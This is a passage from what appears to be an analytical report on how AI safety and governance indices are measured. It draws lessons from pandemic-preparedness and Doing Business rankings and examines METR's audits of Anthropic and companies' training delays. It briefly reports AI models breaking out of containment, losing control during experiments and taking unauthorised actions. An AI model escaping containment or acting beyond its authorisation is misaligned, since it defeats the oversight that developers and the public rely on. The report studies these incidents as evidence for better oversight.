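Now suppose that careful companies find and disclose all their escapes, while careless ones disclose only a quarter. The chance of the public hearing about an escape is still 10% for a careful company but only 5% for a careless one. The same news now raises the probability that the company is careful to 67%:

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.67

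The figures are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed containment failures. A researcher had challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to break out, and it went further than asked. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers may have had similar failures without disclosing them. A scorer who deducts points for disclosed failures but not for silence would reward the companies that look for failures least or disclose the fewest.

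OpenAI can claim only part of this defence. It published a technical report, gave outsiders access and voluntarily disclosed the GitHub incident. But Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, discovered and disclosed it, and the public learned of the 80 or more losses of control through a state prosecutor's investigation. The second calculation therefore fits those events poorly.

The number 80 is also hard to interpret by itself. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone, and "loss of control" could cover anything from a blocked attempt to a break-in. No other developer has published a comparable count. To test whether the index ranks companies correctly, researchers would need every company to report its incidents by the same definition, how much testing it did, and who found each failure. Without those reports, the July attack is weak evidence about whether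 OpenAI is safer than its rivals, though it is strong evidence about how OpenAI handled one set of warnings.

### Companies that mostly use AI

The gap between what companies put in writing and what they do extends well beyond AI developers. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation collected data on 3,000 companies, most of which presumably use AI rather than build leading models. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* summarizes the main results.

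| What companies reported or disclosed | Share |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 44% |
| AI training for staff | 30% |
| Structured training with comprehensive coverage | 12% |
| A policy ensuring that people supervise AI systems | 12% |
| Assessment of AI's environmental impact | 11% |
| A public commitment to follow an AI governance framework | 10% |
| Assessment of AI's impact on human rights | 7% |

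At least 34% of the companies had an AI strategy but had not publicly committed to any framework for governing AI. This gap is between two kinds of document, since a strategy for using AI need not mention its risks. The rows on training are more revealing. An index that counted any training would credit two and a half times as many companies as one that counted only structured and comprehensive training.

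More companies had a policy on human supervision than had committed to a governance framework, so some had adopted a specific rule without making the general promise. Counting public commitments would miss those companies. But the 12% figure counts written policies, and does not show that anyone at those companies had ever overruled an AI system. Digital Watch also reports that three-quarters of companies showed no evidence of a policy for checking the quality of training data. As with the White House scores, some may have had one and not mentioned it.

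Surveys give a more favourable picture. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year, and that the number of AI governance jobs grew by 17% in 2025. About nine in ten businesses in the survey therefore have at least one policy, far above the 10% in the UNESCO data, partly because having any policy is a lower bar than publicly committing to follow a framework. The two sources also cover different businesses, and managers can report policies in a survey that outsiders could not find. The new jobs are better evidence of capacity than the policies, although 48% of the organisations named budget constraints as an obstacle to putting responsible AI into practice and 59% named gaps in knowledge.

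Over roughly the same period, the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. This increase does not show that the policies failed or made companies complacent. If the use of AI grew by more than 55%, incidents per use fell. More journalists were also looking for AI failures, and the totals do not show whether the businesses that adopted policies were the ones that had incidents. A useful comparison would follow the same companies before and after they adopted a policy, alongside similar companies that did not, and measure incidents relative to how much each company used AI.

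## Did preparedness scores predict performance in other fields?

There is hardly any outcome data to test AI readiness scores against, because severe AI accidents are rare and there is no common method for counting them. Older indices in other fields have been tested. The closest parallel is the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which rated countries' readiness for epidemics in October 2019, about two months before China reported the first cases of COVID-19.

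### The Global Health Security Index

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm. According to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Prepared*, the index used 140 questions, grouped into 34 indicators and six categories. Five cover prevention, detection, response, the health system and compliance with international norms. The sixth, "risk environment", covers political and social conditions such as government effectiveness and inequality.

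Researchers scored 195 countries using only public information. NTI's *2021 GHS Index Methodology* (2021) explains that this saved governments the work of reporting and gave them a reason to publish what they could do. It also meant that countries got no credit for capacity that was not publicly documented, as in most AI indices.

The average score was about 40 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom with 77.9 and the Netherlands, Australia and Canada with about 75 each. New Zealand was 35th with 54.0 and Iceland 58th with 46.3.

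Early results from the pandemic reflected badly on preparedness scores. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands last. The rank correlation between preparedness and performance was −0.41, so countries with higher preparedness scores tended to do worse. But the data were rough. Reported recoveries were 124% of cases in New Zealand and under 1% in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, presumably because countries recorded recoveries differently or not at all.

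In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) compared countries' preparedness scores with their COVID-19 deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths (a correlation of 0.31), but the link disappeared in a model that included the age of the population. The death rate was 10% higher for each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over. Scores also explained little about how quickly countries found their first case, which depended mainly on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive from China.

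Haider and colleagues ran the same tests on the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts assess a country's capacities together with its government. It predicted deaths no better than the GHS Index did. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82, so using outside evaluators gave much the same results as reading public documents.

### How good detection can look like failure

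A country that is good at detecting a disease records a larger share of deaths from it. Suppose a prepared country loses 100 people per 100,000 and records 90% of those deaths, while an unprepared one loses 200 per 100,000 and records 40%. Their official death rates are 90 and 80 per 100,000, so the prepared country looks worse even though its true death rate is half as high. This is reporting bias, an error that arises when the capacity being tested also affects how much of the outcome is recorded.

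*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for this in steps. The table compares countries 300 days after their first reported case. A ratio below 1 means a country scoring 10% higher on the index had a lower death rate.

| Death rate used | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Adjusted for missing deaths | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
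| Also adjusted for age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The direction reverses, but the final interval reaches 1, so the index may still have had no relationship with deaths. Age matters because high-scoring countries tend to be rich and have older populations, and COVID-19 was far deadlier for older people. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) similarly attributes most of the paradox to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

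The result also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022) found in *The Global Health Security Index* that, across major EU countries and the United Kingdom, higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55).

### What better death counts showed

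Later studies mostly used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. This measure does not depend on whether a doctor diagnosed COVID-19.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, studied 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

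mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (US death rate × population)

The correlation between preparedness scores and excess mortality was 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 after. With national income held constant, a country scoring five points higher had a mortality ratio 0.21 lower (95% interval 0.06 to 0.37), which is about 12% of the worldwide average of 1.79.

That result depends on whose estimates of excess deaths one uses. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. Many poor countries have incomplete death records, so all three sets of estimates rely on models to fill the gaps. A model that predicts deaths from a country's general characteristics could create or hide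 a link with the index. The research team included staff of NTI and of the Gates Foundation, which helped fund the index, though the team reported the unfavourable results as well.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, had used data from the same Washington institute for 177 countries and found no meaningful link. They examined infections and the share of infected people who died separately, and adjusted for more background factors, including income, air pollution and body weight. Neither the GHS Index nor the Joint External Evaluation was any help in explaining what remained. "We tortured the data looking for a relationship," said one of the researchers, Joseph Dieleman, in Devex's *How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong?*

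Geography may explain some of the disagreement. In a 2025 study described in *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson separated islands from other places and controlled for income and corruption. Outside the islands, a score ten points higher predicted about 27 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people for a place with 100. On islands, the score made no difference. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 and other places 193, probably because islands could close their borders more effectively.

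The most recent test, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), avoids many of the gaps in the data by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. Advanced economies averaged 57.9 on the index and emerging ones 47.4, so much of the overall link may come from the difference between the two groups. Splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a modest effect hard to detect.

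The early finding that countries with higher preparedness scores had more deaths was therefore largely an artefact. There is reasonable evidence that these countries had fewer deaths, but much weaker evidence that the index predicts which of two similarly rich countries will do better.

### Plans, drills and competent governments

Ledesma and colleagues also tested parts of the index separately, which allows a rough comparison of commitment and delivery indicators. A negative correlation means higher scores went with fewer deaths.

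| Part of the index | Kind | Correlation with mortality ratio | Change in ratio per 5 points, after adjusting for income (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | General capacity | −0.60 | −0.21 (−0.32 to −0.10) |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | Delivery | −0.41 | −0.10 (−0.20 to −0.00) |
| Cross-border agreements | Commitment | −0.30 | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |
| International commitments | Commitment | −0.25 | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.01) |
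| National emergency plan | Commitment | −0.23 | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.01) |
| Practising response plans | Delivery | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.29 to 0.06) |

Having a plan predicted little once income was taken into account. The estimated effect of holding drills was larger, but so uncertain that it could be zero. Delivery indicators therefore do not necessarily predict outcomes, and cross-border agreements were better predictors than critics of commitments might expect. The best predictor by far was the government's general competence, which is not specific to epidemics. Boyd et al. and Jang et al. also found that the risk environment category, which includes government competence, had the strongest link with mortality.

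A capacity score also leaves out how leaders decide to use that capacity. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* identifies five jurisdictions that explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it. They had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected in 2020 and 2021, while the rest averaged 166.5 more than expected. Geography helped, but closing a border was a political choice. The GHS Index gave points to countries that had not restricted travel or trade during outbreaks, and Ledesma and colleagues found no relationship between that indicator and deaths.

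The score also omitted trust, or gave it little weight. Bollyky and colleagues found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another. They calculated that raising trust between people to Denmark's level in every country might have cut global infections by 40%, if trust was the cause. The United States had the highest preparedness score but only the 41st-lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues blame conflicting state policies, mixed public messages and early rules that delayed testing.

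Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend the indices as tools for finding gaps in capacity. They argue that laboratories and trained staff are necessary for a good response but do not guarantee one, and that governments cannot hold one another accountable for having good leaders. This is a fair defence of using an index as a checklist, but it does not justify presenting the top-ranked country as the best prepared.

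### Doing Business and the difference between rules and deals

For years, the World Bank's Doing Business reports ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The reports covered 189 countries by 2015 and relied mainly on lawyers, judges and notaries, according to LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015). These experts estimated how much time and money the law required for tasks such as starting a firm or getting a construction permit.

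The Bank also ran Enterprise Surveys, which asked managers how long such tasks had actually taken. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the two sources on construction permits, operating licences and imports, and found that the legal times poorly predicted what firms experienced. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) had already found the two "virtually uncorrelated" in African countries, with the widest gap where the formal rules were heaviest. Experiences varied more between firms in the same country than average conditions did between countries.

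Their explanation is that firms in many poor countries make deals with officials rather than follow the written rules. A firm with connections or money for a bribe gets its permit quickly, while other firms wait. Suppose the law requires 200 days for a permit and most firms get one in 40 by paying an official. If parliament cuts the legal time to 100 days, the country's score improves, but those firms still wait 40 days.

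Doing Business rewarded light regulation, so strict rules lowered a country's score even when nobody enforced them. In an AI governance index, such rules raise the score. Unenforced rules can therefore make a country's Doing Business score too low and its AI governance score too high.

Governments tried to climb the Doing Business ranking. In May 2012 President Vladimir Putin ordered that Russia rise from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and it reached 31st in the edition published that year. Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted India in the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Both leaders named the ranking as a goal in advance, but that does not show how much of the reform would have happened anyway. The Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* also claims that the ranking pushed governments to dismantle labour rights and environmental safeguards.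 This is harder to establish than the fact that governments sought a higher rank, and the institute had campaigned against Doing Business since 2014.

### How the ranking ended

Some pressure reached the people who calculated the scores. In the 2018 edition, China scored 65.3 and ranked 78th. The Bank later corrected the score to 64.5, a change of less than one point that lowered China seven places to 85th. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed about 80,000 documents for the Bank's board and concluded that senior officials, including Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had pressed staff to improve China's result. It found that pressure also came from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim. At the time, the Bank was hoping for China's support in raising more capital.

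Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. Khusoko's *World Bank Discontinues Ease of Doing Business Report* (2021) reported that the 2020 edition also had irregularities in data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The Bank paused the reports after staff raised concerns in June 2020 and ended them on 16 September 2021.

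Measuring practice instead of law would not have prevented this, because an official can alter a survey result as easily as a legal time limit. Published data and staff who are willing to report interference protect against it.

The Bank's replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), does address the gap between law and practice. Its three parts cover regulations, public services and "operational efficiency". The World Bank's *General Methodology* explains that experts supply the data for the first two and firms supply the data for the third through the Enterprise Surveys. The 2025 edition covers 101 economies, and Asia-Plus' *World Bank assesses global business climate* (2026) reports that it drew on 58,000 companies and nearly 5,000 experts and other local respondents.

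On average, economies scored 10% lower for operational efficiency than for regulations, according to Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025*. The two scales measure different things, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much regulation goes unenforced. The separate scores are more useful for identifying places to examine more closely. Azerbaijan ranked first of the 101 economies for financial services with an average score of 87.2, but that average doesn't show the difference between its scores of 94.1 for regulations and 77.5 for efficiency, which are reported in AzRanking's *World Bank's Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan's financial services*.

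### A cybersecurity index that counts commitments

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, publishes the Global Cybersecurity Index to measure countries' commitment to cybersecurity. The index gives up to 20 points in each of five areas: legal measures, technical measures, organisational measures, training and research, and cooperation. Governments answer a questionnaire and supply evidence, which the agency checks.

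Commitment scores rose fast. Saudi Arabia climbed from 46th in the 2017 edition to 13th in the next and joint second in the one after. By 2024, the agency had stopped publishing ranks, and 46 of 194 countries were in the top tier, with at least 95 points out of 100. As with the perfect scores for AI policy in the Oxford index, scores this close to the maximum can hardly show which of these countries would cope best with an attack.

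The United States received 100 points in the edition published in June 2021. Six months earlier, investigators had discovered that hackers had used SolarWinds software to access several federal agencies' networks for most of 2020. This does not refute the index, since a high score is not a guarantee against attacks. The United States is also an unusually attractive target, and because it has many people looking for intruders, counting known breaches would reintroduce the reporting bias of the pandemic studies.

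### Which lessons apply to AI

Reporting bias will be at least as serious for AI. A country that opens a channel for reporting AI incidents will record more of them, just as a careful company may disclose more escapes. Pandemic researchers could correct for this by estimating excess deaths, because many countries register deaths whatever the cause. Nobody keeps a comparable register of everything that goes wrong with computers, so researchers can't estimate the excess due to AI in the same way.

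General government competence probably matters for AI governance too. A weak state will struggle to inspect AI systems for many of the same reasons that it struggles to trace infections. This gives some support to the coefficient that the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI used to reduce the scores of countries with ineffective or corrupt governments. But an index that relies heavily on measures of government competence will mostly rank countries by wealth, as the GHS Index seems to have done.

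Asking the people affected, as the Enterprise Surveys do, could work for some AI rules. Job applicants could say whether an employer had told them about screening software, and developers could say whether a regulator had ever contacted them. It would not work for safeguards against catastrophic misuse, because users seldom see those safeguards unless they are blocked by them.

Correlations are harder to detect in company scorecards than in the health research because there are so few leading developers. With 183 countries, a correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is stronger than about 0.15 in either direction, but with the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, it must be stronger than about 0.67. A study of nine companies would usually miss a correlation as strong as the −0.39 that Ledesma and colleagues found.

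Companies also change faster than countries. Ledesma and colleagues got nearly identical results from the 2019 and 2021 editions of the GHS Index, which suggests that national capacity had barely changed. Anthropic replaced its safety policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July, and developers release new models every few months. If an accident happens two years after a company is graded, the company may have different safeguards, staff and models. Stoto and colleagues warn that prediction is a poor standard for any system in which causes and effects keep changing, and AI fits that description better than public health does.

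Rare disasters make the test harder still. Suppose five of nine companies are careful, with a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and four are careless, with a 5% chance. The chance that none of the nine has a disaster in five years is

0.99²⁵ × 0.95²⁰ = 0.28

If all nine companies were careful, the chance of five years without a disaster would be 0.99⁴⁵, or 64%. Such a record would therefore be only weak evidence that they were careful, and it could not show whether a scorecard had ranked them in the right order.

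## Which indicators are hardest to inflate?

Severe AI accidents are too rare to reveal which indicators predict them. Scorers can still ask how an organisation might earn the points without doing the work. Five tests help:

- Could an organisation satisfy the indicator by publishing a document?
- Does someone independent observe the work?
- Does faking the work cost nearly as much as doing it?
- Is the indicator specific and dated enough for two scorers to agree on it?
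- Does it bear on harm?

The tests apply to the capacity that readers infer from an indicator, rather than to the existence of a strategy or a law.

The cost of faking depends partly on the risk of exposure. Let B be the value of a better score, F the cost of the fake, q the chance that someone exposes it and L the loss that follows. An organisation without the capacity gains by faking it when

B > F + qL

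Suppose a better score is worth $1 million to a company, faking it costs $100,000, and exposure would cost $5 million. Faking pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 18%. If the only loss were a $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation under California's SB 53, faking would pay until the chance of exposure reached 90%. A strategy that nobody intends to carry out costs little to write, and there is hardly anything to expose because the text may contain no false statement.

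### Twelve indicators compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| Indicator | More than a document? | Independent observer? | Costly to fake? | Specific and dated? | Bears on harm? | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published strategy or framework | No | No | No | Partly | No | Nobody has to carry it out |
| Signed pledge | No | No | No | Partly | No | Signatories may promise only what they already do |
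| Budget spent | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | A ministry can relabel ordinary computing costs as AI oversight |
| Qualified staff in post | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Officials on loan or without technical training may fill the posts |
| Inspections and penalties | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | An agency can pursue easy cases, and few penalties may mean good compliance |
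| Incident reports | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | A high count may come from honest reporting |
| Outside testing before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Testers may get too little time, or a different version of the model |
| Audit against the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | A weak framework is easy to follow |
| Emergency exercise | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Staff can rehearse a script that contains no hard decisions |
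| Release or training delayed on safety grounds | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | The company may have had another reason to wait |
| Safety benchmark score | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Developers can train a model to do well on the test |
| Outside findings fixed by a deadline | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Reviewers may record only problems that are easy to fix |

Outside testing before release passes all five tests, provided the testers are independent. Penalties are the hardest national indicator to invent, because a fined company has good reason to object publicly. Inspections are easier to inflate, because an agency can count them however it likes.

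An emergency exercise is more convincing if the organisers publish what went wrong and later report whether they fixed it. This seems to be rare. The World Internet Conference assessors found clear gaps in emergency response, post-incident reviews and cross-border exercises among the 24 countries they studied.

### Auditing a company against its own framework

A compliance audit compares what a company's framework requires with what the company did. If the framework requires tests every three months, for example, the auditor asks for the dates and results. Ratings like those of Stelling and colleagues cover only the framework's text, so they cannot show whether the company followed it.

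Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) set out how such audits could work in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They offer a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each of six decisions: who does the review, what information the reviewer may see, how to judge compliance, what to publish, when to hold the review, and how its findings should affect the development and release of models. They argue that reviews could improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but warn that they add costs and could leak sensitive information or damage a company's reputation.

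In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes a law that would require testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. It would also require frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. The evaluators would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and check that those practices operate as described. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have already voluntarily promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

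However, an auditor needs something definite to check. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Such investigations are compatible with audits, but the objection limits what a clean audit means, because almost any conduct complies with a framework that promises safeguards "as appropriate".

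Wang and colleagues suggest that each commitment state what evidence would show that the company had fulfilled it. Auditors could also list the clauses that were too vague to check. Readers could then distinguish an audit that confirmed 12 promises and found 30 uncheckable from one that confirmed all 42.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic several times, with different levels of access. In May 2026, it judged that the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with weaknesses in its sample size and question framing.

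In a longer assessment, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

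METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability benchmarks. Scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

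Outsiders could not have established this from published results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The results for unreleased models made that much harder to argue.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97,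 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic meets it by observing or expecting progress at that rate, if automation is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thought the company had crossed it. Anthropic had just written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November,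 the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

The August wording was defensible, since the central estimate was below two. But a scorer who gave a point for publishing a risk report would have given it for either version. Only someone who had read the private version could tell that readers were getting a more confident answer than the company had reached.

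### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and describe them in general terms. Mowshowitz points out that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers must therefore trust METR's conclusion that no bottleneck seemed likely to stop the acceleration.

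Deducting points for redactions would discourage companies from giving reviewers access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review from October, had no redactions, even though Anthropic had the right to veto the whole publication. The reviewers based that work solely on the company's internal risk report and called it relatively lightweight. METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also needed few redactions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report marks. The November team saw more sensitive material, so there was more to remove.

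A better indicator would record what the reviewers saw, who could remove information, and whether the reviewers could disclose that something important was missing. A legislature could go further and obtain the unredacted text. Mowshowitz endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena it.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Anthropic chose METR and set the terms. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

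SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The post also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

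METR criticised the February report and found the August one too reassuring, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it is too friendly. The objection about its authority is harder to answer, because METR would have no means of continuing its work if Anthropic ended the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

Evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some factories have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat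 some of the measurements. Those auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

A similar system for AI could charge every large developer a fee and let a public body assign the reviewers. The repeated measurements would be harder to carry over to AI. Two teams can sample the same chimney, but estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Few organisations have the expertise to do the work, so random assignment might also mean choosing between only two or three.

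### A training delay of six weeks

A delay is hard to fake because a company that holds back a model gives up revenue or part of its lead. Several companies have now announced delays. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work after finding that its forthcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough to continue.

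About two weeks later, Anthropic also paused some training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. This commitment is more useful than a promise to slow down, because an embedded evaluator could check whether a team met its criteria before going back.

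In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced at the end of November that Anthropic had done so. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

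Delaying a training run by six weeks may well cost Anthropic a lot, but it probably has little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress. The forecast is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though the forecasters think this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits.

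Anthropic also plans a step that could achieve more, though the company appears to give up less by taking it. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. The same forecasters estimate that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for legislation, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the white-collar milestone by three and a half to five. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty and concern different milestones from the forecast for the pretraining delay. Still, they suggest that a scorer who ranked safety decisions by how much the company gives up could put them in the wrong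 order.

The forecast also leaves out Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay. Better security could stop someone from stealing the model, and better alignment could make it less dangerous, even if the model arrived almost on schedule. It will be easier to judge whether the company has achieved either after January, if it publishes what changed or lets an evaluator do so.

Outsiders also have to take the company's word for the reason for a delay. Anthropic had not published a starting date for the training run, so outsiders could not tell a safety delay from a shortage of chips or a run that was not ready. There is no sign that Anthropic relabeled an ordinary delay as a safety measure, but an index that gave points for safety delays would give companies a reason to do so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the earlier slowdowns were a good first step but that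 the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. A company could get closer to that by giving its training schedule to an embedded evaluator in advance.

### Why a rising safety score may mean little

Safety benchmarks are standard tests of properties such as truthfulness, bias or willingness to help with crime. They measure results, and anyone with access to a model can often rerun them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether the scores measured anything separate from a model's general ability.

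Ren and colleagues reduced many language models' results on ordinary capability tests to one number per model, using the combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. This number accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the results. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark tracked it. TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability, so capability accounted for roughly 64% of the variation in its scores. A company could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model, without doing any work on truthfulness, and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

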